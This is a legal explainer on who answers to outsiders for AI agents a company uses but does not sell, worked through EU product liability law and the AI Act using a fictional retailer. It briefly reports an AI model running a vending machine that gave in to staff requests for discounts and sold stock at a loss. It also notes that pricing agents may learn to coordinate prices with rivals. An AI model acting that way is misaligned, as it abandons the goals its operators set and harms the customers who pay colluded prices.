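# Accountability for AI agents that companies use on outsiders but do not sell

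## What are in-house AI agents, and who is affected by them?

An in-house AI agent is an AI system that a company uses to take actions on its behalf but does not sell or license to others. Companies can use such agents to screen job applications, bargain with suppliers, set prices or handle complaints. The people and businesses on the other side of those dealings did not buy or choose the system and may not know it exists. Here, "outsider" means anyone in that position, such as an applicant, customer, supplier or member of the public.

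Outsiders are in an awkward legal position because legislators wrote many of the rules on products and AI with suppliers in mind. A manufacturer that sells a faulty kettle owes duties because it supplied the kettle to others, and a software firm that sells a hiring tool can owe duties for the same reason. A company that builds a hiring tool for its own use hasn't supplied it to anyone, though it may reject just as many applicants. Other laws, such as those on discrimination and data protection, depend less on whether a company sold something and more on what it did to a person. Whether an outsider can hold anyone to account depends on which of these laws apply and whether the outsider can use them in practice.

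### Agents and advisers

*Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) describes agents as systems that act on their own in pursuit of complex goals, with only light human supervision. It opens with an example from 2025, when the AI company Anthropic put its model Claude in charge of a small vending machine in its own offices and told it to choose the stock, set the prices and make a profit. By the end of the month the machine had lost money. Claude had repeatedly sold novelty metal cubes below cost and given steep discounts to employees who asked for them. A later version at the headquarters of the *Wall Street Journal* lost more than $1,000 and gave away a PlayStation. The sums are trivial, but the example shows the difference between acting and advising. If Claude had only suggested a price for the cubes, a manager could have noticed that it was too low.

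The Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF), which brings together four British regulators responsible for competition, finance, data protection and communications, defines agents in much the same way. Its *The Future of Agentic AI* (2026), a discussion paper and not a statement of policy, describes an agent as a system that takes in data, makes decisions and carries them out. An agent may break a goal into smaller tasks, fetch information from databases or other agents, make a payment, and store a record of past dealings for later use. Looking up information does not by itself make a system an agent, since many assistants do that too.

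The two definitions differ on older technology. Gardhouse and colleagues mean systems that plan over long sequences of steps, most of which are now built on large language models. The DRCF counts any algorithmic system that decides and acts, including the recommender systems that choose what an online shop displays. The broader definition is more useful for outsiders, because a pricing system can change what thousands of shoppers pay without containing a language model or planning anything.

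A language model goes from adviser to agent largely through the tools that developers connect to it, which are small programs that let it do things like search a database or send an email. *How are AI agents used?* (2026) tracked downloads of about 177,000 such tools over 16 months, ending in early 2026. Over that period, tools that can change something, not just read it, rose from 27% of downloads to 65%. Download counts don't measure how the tools were used, but developers are clearly equipping models to act.

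### A retailer with three agents

Halden is a fictional retailer that sells furniture and household goods in its shops and online, in the European Union, Britain and several American states. It runs three agents.

The bargaining agent negotiates contract renewals with Halden's 900 suppliers. Halden's buyers give it a target price, a preferred payment period and limits. Within those limits, it makes offers, answers counter-offers and closes the deal. A lamp maker with eleven employees may agree to wait 90 days for payment, up from 30, in an exchange of messages that no human at Halden took part in.

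The hiring agent reads every job application, scores it against the job description and ranks the applicants. A recruiter looks at the top thirty, and the agent sends everyone else a rejection. For the applicant in thirty-first place, the ranking seems to be the whole decision. Halden might describe it as advice to the recruiter, but that is accurate only for the top thirty. Many disputes over hiring software depend on this point, because a system that only ranks applicants can still determine who is rejected when nobody reads below a certain rank.

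The pricing agent sets an individual price for each shopper who logs in to Halden's app, based on past purchases, location and time of day. Two neighbours can look at the same table at the same moment and be shown €240 and €265, and neither sees the other's price.

The applicant has no contract with Halden, while the shopper has one for a table. The lamp maker has a contract whose terms the agent negotiated, but as a business it generally falls outside the laws that protect consumers and employees. The effects can also reach people who never deal with Halden. The DRCF warns that pricing agents may learn to coordinate with one another even if no one intended it. If Halden's agent coordinated prices with a competitor's agent, the competitor's customers would also pay more.

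### Build, configure or buy

A case like this involves up to four parties: the model maker, which trains the underlying AI model; a vendor, which turns a model into a finished product; the company that runs the agent; and the outsider. The number depends on how the company got its agent, and people often call three quite different arrangements "using AI".

Halden's own data team built the pricing agent from the company's sales records. For the bargaining and hiring agents, Halden pays a model maker for access to a general-purpose language model, and has added its own instructions and documents and connections to its email and applicant database. All three are in-house agents. If Halden had instead licensed a finished screening product from a vendor, as many employers do, that product would not be an in-house agent, because the vendor sold it as a hiring tool and a law that puts duties on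 sellers of hiring tools would apply to the vendor.

| Arrangement | Who makes the agent | Contracts behind the agent | What someone sold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build | Halden | None for the agent itself, though perhaps for data or computing power | No AI system |
| Configure | Halden, on a model maker's model | Model maker with Halden | A general-purpose model |
| Buy | A vendor | Vendor with Halden; often model maker with vendor | A finished hiring, bargaining or pricing tool |

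The outsider has no contract with the model maker or the vendor in any of these rows. Any contract the outsider has is with Halden. The outsider also can't tell which row applies, because the rejected applicant gets the same email however Halden obtained the software.

Configuring is probably the hardest of the three to fit into rules about selling, because Halden bought a general-purpose model and only later turned it into a system that rejects applicants. The model maker may not know that Halden uses its model for hiring, and Halden may know little about how the model was trained and tested. Gardhouse and colleagues discuss this as a problem of "many hands" and argue that agents widen the gaps in what model makers, system builders and users know about one another's work. The EU's AI Act divides duties between a "provider", roughly whoever develops a system and releases it or starts using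 it under its own name, and a "deployer", whoever uses it in a business. One company can be both.

Companies appear to be moving away from buying finished software. *The state of AI in 2026*, a McKinsey survey report (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and Chui, 2026), found that 32% of respondents said their organisations had decided against buying at least one software product or feature because AI coding tools let them build it themselves. The question covered all software, so the result is only indirect evidence about agents. Still, each such decision removes a sale, along with any duties the sale would have triggered.

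The Office for National Statistics (ONS) found in June 2026 that British businesses most often get their AI as free software or as purchased software and services, rather than developing it in-house. It is unclear how to classify a configured agent, since a company that pays for a model and builds the rest could reasonably report both a purchase and in-house development. The ONS is also still considering how to record AI that a company develops for itself, which has no market price, in the figures for national output.

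### How many companies use them

Surveys of business AI rarely measure how many companies let a system act on outsiders, but an official Canadian survey comes fairly close. According to Statistics Canada's *Analysis on artificial intelligence use by businesses in Canada* (2026), 19.2% of businesses had used AI to produce goods or deliver services in the previous twelve months, and 13.7% of those used AI-based decision-making systems. That is about 2.6% of all businesses. The same calculation gives 0.7% for the year before. The category will include some systems that decide only internal matters, such as when to reorder stock, and will miss some agents that companies reported under another heading, such as chatbots.

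Large companies are much further along in adopting AI agents. In the McKinsey survey, 40% of respondents from organisations with revenues above $1 billion said they were scaling up agents in at least one part of the business, up from 27% a year earlier. Among smaller organisations the share stayed at 22%. These are shares of respondents, not of all companies. The agents they described were mostly in IT, knowledge management and software engineering, where they usually affect the company's own staff.

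An American survey suggests that bargaining with suppliers is the least typical of the three tasks at Halden. Using US Census Bureau data, Bonney, Breaux and colleagues (2026) found in *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* that about 18% of firms used AI. Of those, 52% used it in sales and marketing, where a pricing agent might well be used, while sourcing was among the functions where AI was rarest. Only about one in ten businesses answered the survey, but that was still some 117,000.

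A count of companies also understates how many people these systems affect. Large companies are furthest ahead with agents, and one large retailer with a pricing agent may set prices for more people than several thousand small firms combined.

### What brings a law into play

Whether a law applies to Halden depends on its scoping rule and its trigger. The scoping rule sets out which persons, systems and activities the law covers. The trigger is the event or fact that starts the law's duties.

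Suppose that one law requires anyone who sells hiring software to test it for bias before the sale, and that another requires anyone who rejects an applicant by automated means to explain why. Because Halden never sells its agent, the first law doesn't require it to test the agent, however many applicants the agent rejects. But the second law requires Halden to explain every rejection the agent sends, whether Halden built the software or bought it.

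A company can be covered by a law but have few duties under it. Gardhouse and colleagues point out that most AI agents meet the EU AI Act's definition of an AI system, but most of the Act's duties apply only to "high-risk" systems, a category that depends largely on what a system is for. Legislators could also make a law apply based on something other than a sale or a decision, such as the first use of a system or the scale of its effect on people.

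### Four ways accountability can fail

Sometimes nobody owes the outsider a duty. If no law limits the payment terms that a large buyer may press on a small supplier, a lamp maker that must wait 90 days for payment has no legal complaint, whether a person or a program pressed for those terms. Using AI does not by itself make a lawful outcome wrongful, even if the outsider dislikes it.

In other cases a duty exists but is owed to someone else. The model maker may promise Halden, in the contract between them, that the model meets certain standards. If it does not, Halden can complain, but an applicant whom the model misjudged generally cannot, because a contract usually gives rights only to the parties who made it. Similarly, under some regulatory duties the company answers to a public authority, and an outsider can do little more than write to that authority and hope it acts.

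A company can also breach some duties without the outsider being able to see it. Halden must not charge a shopper more because of her ethnic origin, but she sees only her own price and has nothing to compare it with. The rejected applicant does not know how the agent scored anyone else. The DRCF gives the example of a customer who may find it difficult to contest an agent's refusal of a refund, and it expects systems of several agents to be even less transparent. The same regulators insist that an agent's autonomy does not reduce a company's responsibility for obeying the law. A company therefore cannot excuse a breach by blaming the software, but this helps only outsiders who know that a breach has occurred.

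Finally, an outsider who can prove a breach may still get nothing. The law may provide for a fine paid to the state but no compensation for the outsider. Or the loss may be too small to sue over. A shopper who overpaid by €25 will not hire a lawyer, even if Halden took the same amount from 100,000 others.

Each failure needs a different remedy. Telling shoppers that an algorithm set their price might help when nobody can see a breach, but it does nothing for a lamp maker if nobody owes them a duty. A new duty to test hiring software helps applicants less than it seems to if only a regulator can enforce it and lacks the staff to do so.

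## Are makers liable for things they use but never sell?

Strict product liability makes a manufacturer pay for harm caused by a defect in its product, even if it took every reasonable care. This would help outsiders, who would have to prove carelessness in a negligence suit but can rarely see how a company built or tested its AI agent.

American courts generally apply strict liability only to companies that sell a product or otherwise supply it to others. EU law also covers companies that make a product for their own use. A new directive that takes effect on 9 December 2026 makes this explicit and counts software as a product. The directive will still do little for most people who deal with Halden's three agents, because it compensates for injury, damaged property and lost data, but not for a lost job or a high price.

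### Why the law looked for a seller

Much of American product liability law comes from the Restatements of Torts, in which the American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and academics, sets out what it takes the law to be. A Restatement has no force until a court adopts it, but many courts have. Section 402A of the second Restatement, from 1965, made sellers strictly liable for dangerously defective products. One reason given in the commentary is that a company that markets a product invites the public to rely on it. Another is that the company can insure against accidents and add the premium to the price, which spreads the loss among buyers instead of leaving the injured person to bear it all. Courts and scholars often add that whoever profits from a product should pay for the harm it does.

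Only the point about reliance really depends on there being a seller. Halden profits from its pricing agent without selling it, and could spread the cost of any harm over the price of its sofas. It has not invited shoppers to rely on the agent, but that is partly because they may not know it exists.

The third Restatement, from 1998, kept the link to trade. Section 1 makes a business strictly liable if it sells or otherwise distributes a defective product and the defect harms people or property. Under section 20, a business sells a product when it transfers ownership commercially, and "otherwise distributes" one when it provides it to someone else for use or consumption, as with a rental car or a free sample. Either way, the product has to pass to another person. Halden's pricing agent stays on Halden's servers, and the shopper receives only a price.

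In *Armstrong Rubber Co. v. Urquidez* (1978), the Supreme Court of Texas had already considered whether the older rule covered a product that its maker never sold. Armstrong tested its tires at a track near Pecos that another company owned and staffed. Clemente Urquidez, one of that company's drivers, was taking an Armstrong truck around the track at 60 miles an hour when its left front tire blew out. The truck ran into soft sand and overturned, killing him. Armstrong had supplied that tire only to keep the truck running while other tires were tested, but it was of the same quality as those Armstrong sold across the country. A jury found the tire defective. The trial court awarded $75,000 to Urquidez's widow and $12,000 to his son, and an appeal court agreed.

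The Supreme Court of Texas reversed both decisions, and the family recovered nothing. The court accepted that strict liability does not require an actual sale, but held that a manufacturer must release the product to the consuming public in some way. This tire had never left the testing process. Armstrong sold similar tires, but the court held that the tire that caused the harm must itself have entered the stream of commerce. The family cited cases from other states about products that companies had only lent, such as a car that a garage lent a customer during a repair. The court answered that each of those loans had accompanied a sale of goods or services. It did not dispute the appeal court's view that liability would spread losses and reduce injuries, but it was unwilling to extend the rule on that basis.

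On the same reasoning, someone whom Halden's software injured in Texas would gain nothing by showing that vendors sell near-identical software to other retailers.

### The kidney and the mattress

The EU's first product liability directive, from 1985, contained a defence that looks much like Armstrong's. A producer was not liable if it had not put the product "into circulation". In *Veedfald* (2001), the European Court of Justice had to decide whether the defence protected a hospital authority that made a product for its own use.

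In November 1990, Henning Veedfald was due to receive a kidney from his brother at a Danish hospital. After surgeons removed the kidney, staff flushed it with a fluid to prepare it for the transplant. The fluid was defective, an artery in the kidney became blocked, and the kidney was unusable. The dispensary of another hospital owned by the same county had made the fluid. The county argued that Veedfald had never meant to buy the fluid, and that the fluid had never left the "sphere of control" of the people who made and used it.

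The court rejected the argument. It interpreted the defence narrowly because it was an exception to the general rule, and took it to be mainly for cases in which someone other than the producer lets a product out of the manufacturing process. The fluid had stayed within the hospitals, but a patient has to enter a hospital to receive treatment, so it did not matter whether the hospital had made the fluid or bought it from someone else. The county also argued that it had no business purpose, since taxpayers paid for the treatment. The court rejected this too, noting that the county had admitted that a private hospital would be liable.

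*Veedfald* contradicts *Armstrong Rubber* on the central point, but it does not cover everything that a company makes for itself, because the court relied on the patient having to come to the hospital. A job applicant who has to use Halden's online system is arguably in a similar position. The judgment is less clear about a pedestrian who collides with one of Halden's delivery robots, since she did not have to deal with Halden.

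The European Court of Justice set another boundary ten years later, in *Dutrueux* (2011). Thomas Dutrueux, aged 13, was burned during an operation in Besançon because the temperature control of a heated mattress was faulty. The hospital had not made the mattress. French courts nevertheless ordered it to pay him €9,000 and a public health insurance fund nearly €6,000, under a French rule that makes public hospitals liable for faulty equipment even when they have done nothing wrong. The hospital argued that under EU law only the manufacturer could be liable.

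The Court of Justice disagreed. The 1985 directive dealt with companies in the chain that produces and markets a product, and a hospital that merely uses a mattress is not in that chain. The directive therefore did not make the hospital liable, but it allowed France to do so as long as the patient and the hospital could still pursue the manufacturer. *Veedfald* was different because the hospital authority there was also the producer. The Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, then upheld the award in *N° 327449* (2012).

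Halden's liability therefore depends on whether it builds an agent or licenses one, even if the two agents are identical. If Halden builds the agent, it is the producer. If a vendor builds it, an injured person must claim against the vendor unless national law has a rule like the French one, which protects hospital patients but not shoppers.

### How the new directive covers own use

The 1985 directive left it uncertain whether software was a product. Its replacement, the European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), includes software in the definition. In the agreed text, *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024), the recitals (explanatory paragraphs before the articles) list AI systems as an example and cover software whether it runs on a device or in the cloud. They exclude information, such as the contents of an e-book. The directive also excludes free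 and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. But if Halden built an open-source component into its own agent, Halden could be liable for defects in that component.

The definition of a manufacturer includes anyone who "develops, manufactures or produces a product for their own use". Halden therefore counts as the manufacturer of the pricing agent its data team built.

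Under the directive, a manufacturer can be liable once it either places a product on the market, which means supplying it there for the first time, or puts it into service. Halden did the second, which happens when a product that nobody has yet placed on the market is first used commercially in the Union, whether or not anyone pays. A manufacturer can escape liability by proving that it did neither, but Halden could not prove this once its agent had set a price for a real shopper in the EU.

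The legislators seem to have had physical things in mind. Their examples of products that may go into service without being sold first are lifts, machinery and medical devices. They also mention products that an organisation makes to provide a publicly funded service, which describes Veedfald's fluid almost exactly. No court has yet applied the definition to a pricing system, but the wording does not limit it to physical products, and the same directive expressly includes software.

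Halden's liability is less clear for the hiring and bargaining agents, which it configured from a language model that someone else had already placed on the market. Halden could argue that it is only a user, like the hospital in Besançon. A court could instead treat each agent as a new product and the model as one of its components. Halden would then be liable for a defect in the agent, including one that came from the model. If the model was defective, the injured person could also sue the model maker, and recover the full amount from either company.

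Alternatively, Halden may have substantially modified the model. Where product safety law has no test of its own, a modification is substantial if it changes the product's purpose, performance or type in a way the manufacturer did not foresee in its risk assessment, and also creates a new hazard or increases the risk. A company that makes such a change outside the original manufacturer's control and puts the result into service counts as a manufacturer. But the maker of a general-purpose model may well have foreseen that customers would use it for hiring. If so, there is no substantial modification, and the argument about components looks stronger.

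If Halden had licensed a finished tool, the vendor would be the manufacturer. Halden would also count as one only if it did something like put its own name on the tool and present itself as the maker.

### Defects and how to prove them

Under the EU's Product Liability Directive, a product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect or that the law requires. Being unfit for use is not enough. An AI hiring agent that overlooks the best applicant performs poorly, but that does not make it unsafe.

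Where safety is at stake, the rules are strict about software that changes. Courts must consider the effect of a product's ability to keep learning, and a manufacturer that designs a product capable of unexpected behaviour remains liable for the resulting harm. Manufacturers can normally avoid liability by showing that a defect probably arose after release, but not if the defect is due to software still under their control. An in-house agent is always under its maker's control. Halden could try to prove that the most advanced scientific knowledge available could not have revealed the defect, but showing that Halden itself did not know about it would not be enough.

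Suppose that Halden writes the navigation software for its own delivery robots, and one of them knocks over a pedestrian and breaks her wrist. She has bought nothing from Halden, but she can claim under the directive. In principle she has to prove that the software was defective, that she suffered damage and that the defect caused it. The directive eases this in several ways:

- If she presents enough evidence to make her claim plausible, the court can order Halden to disclose relevant evidence, such as the robot's logs. The order must be proportionate, and the court can protect trade secrets. If Halden does not comply, the court must presume that the software was defective.
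- The court must also presume a defect if she shows that the software breached a mandatory safety rule designed to prevent that kind of injury, or that the robot obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use.
- Once she has established a defect, the court must presume that it caused her injury if defects of that kind typically cause such injuries.
- If proof remains excessively difficult despite disclosure, for instance because of technical complexity, she need only show that a defect or a causal link is likely.

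Halden may rebut any of these presumptions. But under the recitals, a claimant does not have to explain how an AI system works or why its complexity makes her case hard to prove. This may help a claimant who has never seen the software as much as strict liability does.

### When and where it applies

The directive covers products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026. The original text had "after 9 December", which left products released on the 9th under neither directive, since the old one covers only products released before that day. The Council of the European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2025) corrected the date.

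Halden's existing agents mostly stay under the old rules. Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) notes that a substantial modification or update after the deadline may bring an older product under the new rules. The recitals extend this to changes caused by an AI system's continued learning. A routine bug fix would not bring an agent under the new rules, but they could well cover one that Halden launched in 2025 and later rebuilt for a riskier task.

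A directive takes effect through national law, which many governments are late to pass. By September 2026, according to Lanphear, Speier and Vandenberghe (2026), only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished. Twelve other countries had draft laws, seven had taken first steps without publishing a draft, and Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain had made no known public progress. Germany's parliament passed its law in early October, according to the press release *Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026). Five days before the deadline, Januschewsky (2026) reported in *Neue Produkthaftung* that Austria's government had still not put a bill before parliament.

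People generally cannot enforce a directive directly against a private company, so an injured outsider in a country that misses the deadline has to rely on existing national law, which judges must interpret in line with the directive as far as they can. Alternatively, the outsider can try to claim compensation from the state for its delay.

National versions of the directive will also differ, although it generally forbids countries to be stricter or more lenient. Finland and Sweden left the word "excessive" out of their drafts, as Lanphear and colleagues point out, so a claimant there might need to show only that proof is difficult. It is doubtful whether the directive allows this. Denmark and Finland differ on disclosure, according to an August 2026 update to *EU Member States Begin Rolling Out New Product Liability Rules* (Freeman, Oberschelp de Meneses and colleagues, 2025). Finland's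 draft lets courts order only a clearer presentation of existing evidence, and rules out fines for companies that refuse. Denmark's lets courts order a company to compile existing information into new documents, which would be more useful to a pedestrian faced with millions of lines of robot logs.

### Which losses count

Only individuals can claim for their losses under the directive, and only for three kinds of damage. The first is death or personal injury, including medically recognised psychological harm. The second is damage to property, except the defective product itself and anything the owner uses exclusively for work. The third is the loss or corruption of data, unless the owner uses the data professionally. The directive sets no minimum amount, whereas the old one excluded property damage below €500. Compensation also covers resulting financial losses and, where national law allows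 it, pain and suffering.

The European Parliament and Council stated that pure economic loss, privacy infringements and discrimination should not by themselves trigger liability. Pure economic loss is money someone loses without any injury or property damage, such as the extra €25 a shopper pays for a table.

One reason for the limit is that the directive is about safety, and a faulty pricing rule can cost millions of people small sums without endangering any of them. Another is that other laws already deal with discrimination and privacy, and the directive leaves claims under them intact. But the limit excludes most of what agents like Halden's do to outsiders. The European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive to help people prove fault in other claims, but later withdrew it.

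If the lamp maker is a company, it cannot claim under the directive, because only human beings can. A sole trader who made lamps could not claim for having to wait 90 days for payment either, because the directive does not cover purely financial loss. Even if a malfunction in the bargaining agent wiped the trader's order book, the trader could not claim for the lost data, because the directive does not cover professional data.

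The shopper is a human being, but her overpayment is also a purely financial loss. She could claim if a fault in Halden's app destroyed the family photographs on her phone and she had to pay to recover them. If she could restore them from a backup for free, she would probably have no material loss to claim for.

The rejected applicant perhaps has the most to lose, but she has almost no claim. The directive does not compensate for a lost job opportunity, which is an economic loss, or for discrimination as such, even if she can prove that the agent marked her down because of her ethnic origin. If the rejection led to a diagnosed depressive illness, that would count as personal injury, but she would have to show that the agent was unsafe, not merely unfair, and that it caused the illness. That would be hard, because human recruiters also reject people every day.

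The directive does cover lost earnings when they result from an injury. If the pedestrian with the broken wrist is a decorator who cannot work for three months, Halden owes her the income she loses. But if Halden's hiring agent wrongly rejects her and she spends the same three months without work, she cannot recover anything under the directive.

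## Does the EU AI Act cover AI that a company builds for its own use?

In most cases, the EU AI Act applies to a company that builds an AI system and starts using it, even if the company never sells the system. But most of the Act's duties apply only to systems with a purpose that the Act lists as high-risk. Of Halden's three agents, only the hiring agent clearly has such a purpose, and the duties for that agent do not begin until December 2027.

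Unlike the product liability directive, the AI Act is a regulation, so it binds companies directly, without national laws to implement it. Legislators modelled much of it on product safety law, which is why its main terms concern providers and markets, although it is also meant to protect fundamental rights.

### Provider and deployer at once

Article 3 of the Act defines a provider as a company or other body that develops an AI system, or has one developed, and places it on the market or puts it into service under its own name, whether or not anyone pays for it. A deployer is anyone "using an AI system under its authority", except for personal purposes outside work.

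The definition of "putting into service" matters most for a company like Halden. It covers "the supply of an AI system for first use directly to the deployer", as when a vendor delivers software to a customer. It also covers supply "for own use in the Union for its intended purpose".

If Halden's data team had built the hiring agent from scratch, Halden would be both its provider and its deployer. It would have become the provider when the agent ranked its first real applicant for a job in Lyon, because it had developed the system and put it into service for its own use. It would be the deployer because it uses the agent in its business.

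Being both provider and deployer gives Halden more duties but removes a check. The Act calls for the provider to write instructions for the deployer, and for the deployer to follow them and report any risks back. When one company has both roles, one department writes instructions for another, and there is no customer to complain that they are inadequate or switch to another provider.

Under Article 2, the Act covers providers that release systems in the Union, wherever they are based, and deployers that are based or located in the Union. It also covers providers and deployers elsewhere if "the output produced by the AI system is used in the Union". Halden therefore could not avoid the Act by having an American sister company run the hiring agent in Ohio and email the rankings to a shop manager in Lyon.

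If Halden's Dublin office uses the agent to fill a job in Leeds, Halden is a deployer in the Union and the Act seems to apply to it. But as Gardhouse and colleagues note, the Act covers affected people who are located in the EU, so an applicant in Leeds may be unable to use the rights that the Act gives to people affected by a decision.

### Is "own use" enough?

Pistillo (2026), in *Internal deployment in the AI Act*, treats whether the Act applies to internal systems as an open question, because no provision expressly covers them. California's Senate Bill 53, by contrast, expressly requires large AI developers to manage catastrophic risks from the internal use of their models. Pistillo focuses mainly on such developers, which often use new models internally before releasing them. OpenAI, for example, had GPT-4 available internally for six months before releasing it to the public. But the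 Act's relevant definitions also apply to other companies, such as retailers.

Pistillo finds four ways to bring internal use within the Act. The most direct relies on the Act's reference to the supply of a system "for own use". The Act does not define "supply", but other EU product rules use it to mean making something available, and a company can make a system available to its own staff. If a company could not supply a system to itself, the words "for own use" would have no purpose. The Act's definition of an AI system also does not distinguish between internal and external systems.

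A bolder argument is that internal use counts as placing a system on the market. The Act defines this as first making the system available on the Union market "in the course of a commercial activity", even for free. The EU's deforestation regulation counts use in a trader's own business as commercial activity, so a company that gives its staff a new tool might be placing it on the market. Pistillo doubts that this reading fits the ordinary meaning of the words. It would also leave little difference between placing on the market and putting into service. The definition of the first refers to use "on the Union market" and the definition of the second only to use "in the Union", which suggests that the legislators meant different things.

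The remaining two arguments do not depend on how a system was released. A company based in the Union is a deployer if it uses an AI system, and the definition does not limit the kind of use. A company outside the Union falls under the Act when someone uses its system's output in the Union, as in the Ohio example.

The choice of argument affects which duties Halden has. If Halden were only a deployer, it would have to use the hiring agent properly and tell applicants about it, but would not have to meet the design and testing requirements for providers. To hold Halden to those requirements, an authority would need to show that Halden put the agent into service or placed it on the market.

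The argument that the Act covers a company's own use seems strong enough for a tool that ranks job applicants. Apollo Research's *Internal Deployment of AI Models and Systems in the EU AI Act* (2025), a summary of an earlier version of the analysis, describes it as a clear-cut rule that making a system available or using it in the EU triggers the Act, whether the system is internal or external. No court has yet ruled on this.

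### Research and testing

A company might try to keep an internal system out of the Act's scope by using either of its two research exemptions. Article 2(6) exempts systems and models "specifically developed and put into service" solely for scientific research and development. Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development before a system is released.

Article 2(6) exempts an AI system only if a company both builds and uses it for science alone, and a recital confirms that other systems used in research stay within the Act. Halden built its agents to hire, buy and sell, so none of them qualifies.

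The exemption is harder to apply to an AI company that uses a model to help develop its next one. The Act contrasts scientific research with "product-oriented" research but defines neither. Pistillo borrows a similar distinction from the EU's chemicals regulation, which describes scientific research as done under controlled conditions and in small quantities, and product research as aimed at developing or improving something for use. On this approach, training a small model to study how deception arises would count as scientific research, but making a company's training process more efficient would not.

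Pistillo also gives reasons for caution about using scale to identify scientific research. Some clearly scientific projects are enormous, such as the Large Hadron Collider, and EU data protection law describes scientific research without referring to scale. Purpose is not a reliable test either, because a laboratory discovery may end up in a product the following year.

Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development from the Act until the company puts the system into service. Halden's data team can therefore test the hiring agent on last year's applications, as long as the results affect nobody. The exemption expressly excludes testing in real-world conditions, so Halden could not avoid the Act by running the agent on live applications for six months and calling it a pilot. Which earlier activities count as research, testing or development is less clear, but this matters more to the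 company than to outsiders, who are affected only once someone uses the system on them.

### A separate rule for general-purpose models

The Act treats general-purpose models, such as large language models, separately from AI systems. A system is one or more models combined with other components, such as an interface or a connection to a database. Article 2 covers systems that a company places on the market or puts into service, but for models it mentions only placing on the market. Read literally, the article would let a company train a powerful model and use it only internally without owing any of the duties that apply to models.

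Under Recital 97, if a company builds its own model into its own AI system and puts that system into service, the model counts as placed on the market. Pistillo finds this a more persuasive argument for coverage than stretching the definition of placing on the market, since companies rarely use a bare model for anything important. A model has to be part of a system to read emails, search files or run code. Pistillo adds that it would be strange for the Act to cover internal systems built on weaker, specialised models but not those built on the most capable ones, as the opposite reading implies.

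The same recital exempts a model from the duties if a company built it and uses it only internally, as long as no product or service for outsiders depends on that use and "the rights of natural persons are not affected". Under the Commission's July 2025 guidelines on general-purpose models, internal use likewise counts as placing the model on the market if it is essential to a product or service for third parties or affects people's rights.

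Suppose a model maker trains a model that it never releases. If staff use it only to tidy up meeting notes, the exception probably applies. If the company also uses it to screen job applicants, the model affects their rights and the exception does not apply. This is one of the few places in the Act where the effect on outsiders, rather than a sale or a release, determines whether duties exist. However, the exception appears only in a recital, which the Court of Justice can use to interpret the Act's articles but not to override them.

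Providers of general-purpose models must keep technical documentation, give information to companies that build on the model, follow a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Providers of the most powerful models must also assess and reduce systemic risks. These duties don't give a rejected applicant a claim. They also fall on the model maker rather than Halden, because Halden trained no language model and only pays for access to one.

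### Which purposes are high-risk

Article 6 classifies an AI system as high-risk in two situations. The first is when the AI is in a product that needs an outside safety check under EU law, such as certain machines and medical devices. The second, which matters more for Halden, is when the AI has a purpose listed in Annex III. The annex names eight broad areas, including employment and essential services, but only the uses listed within each area count.

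A system's purpose is the use its provider intends, as shown in the instructions, sales materials and technical documentation. A vendor has to tell customers what its product does, and much of that information is public. Halden writes its documentation for its own staff, so outsiders generally cannot check it against what the agent does.

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) give many examples of how to apply the list. EU AI Regulation Decoded (2026), a newsletter, reported that the consultation on the draft would run until 23 July and that the Commission planned to adopt a final version by the end of the year. The Commission does not appear to have done so by early December. The final guidelines will not be binding, because only the Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but national authorities will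 probably follow them.

Four entries are the most relevant to companies like Halden. Most of the examples in the last column come from the draft.

| Annex III entry | What it covers | What falls outside it or is exempt |
|---|---|---|
| 4(a): recruitment | Targeting job adverts, filtering applications, evaluating candidates | Scheduling interviews; confirming a professional licence |
| 4(b): managing work | Decisions on terms of work, promotion and dismissal; allocating tasks by personal traits; monitoring performance | Allocating office space; setting lunch times within a shift |
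| 5(b): credit | Judging whether people can and will repay, or giving them a credit score | Detecting financial fraud; setting prices only |
| 5(c): insurance | Assessing risk and setting prices for life and health insurance | Other insurance, such as for cars |

### The hiring agent

Halden's hiring agent scores and ranks applicants, so it falls under the entry on recruitment even though a recruiter looks at the top thirty. According to the European Commission, human involvement cannot change a system's purpose, so it does not affect whether the system is on the list. In one of the draft's examples, recruiters can override a ranking, but the system is still high-risk because its ranking is a primary input to their decision. Arguing that the agent only advises might help Halden under other laws, but it would not help under the AI Act.

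Halden could instead try to use the exception in Article 6(3). It applies to systems that only perform a narrow procedural task, improve work that a person has already finished, check past decisions for inconsistencies, or prepare material for a later assessment. The provider itself decides whether its system qualifies, but must document its reasons and register the system in an EU database. Authorities can fine a provider if they find that it misclassified a system to avoid the rules.

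The exception does not cover systems that profile people, which means using personal data to evaluate things like their behaviour, reliability or performance at work. Scoring an applicant against a job description almost certainly counts as profiling. Even without profiling, scoring and ranking are not narrow procedural tasks under the draft. Software can be exempt if it sorts the information in CVs into a searchable database, but not if it recommends which applicants to interview.

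The draft also covers agents that a company splits into parts. Suppose Halden used one program to turn CVs into tables, another to compare the tables with the job description and a third to send the emails. The first and third might each look like simple office software. But if the parts together influence who gets an interview, the draft treats them as a single high-risk system. It expressly extends this to agents that work through linked actions. Without this rule, a company could avoid regulation by dividing the work into small enough steps.

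Human involvement may help show that a system's task is only preparatory. But the Commission states that a provider cannot make a system low-risk simply by requiring a person to be involved. This seems right for Halden, where the recruiter never sees the applicant ranked thirty-first.

### The pricing and bargaining agents

The pricing agent is probably not high-risk, because Annex III covers pricing only for life and health insurance, and Halden sells furniture. The agent does profile shoppers, but profiling only prevents systems already listed in Annex III from using the exception to high-risk classification.

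That could change if Halden let shoppers pay in instalments. According to the draft, the entry on credit covers a system that both judges whether a person can repay and sets the price of the credit, but not one that only sets prices, even if it uses data from a credit check. The credit must also give access to an essential service. The draft counts loans and credit in general as essential, but not special loans such as those for holidays, so it is unclear whether a loan for a sofa would count.

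Some pricing could also break the Act's bans, which apply regardless of a system's risk category or whether anyone sold it. Article 5 prohibits using AI to exploit vulnerabilities due to people's age, disability or social or economic situation, if this distorts their behaviour and causes or is likely to cause significant harm. Charging one neighbour €25 more for a table is very unlikely to meet that test.

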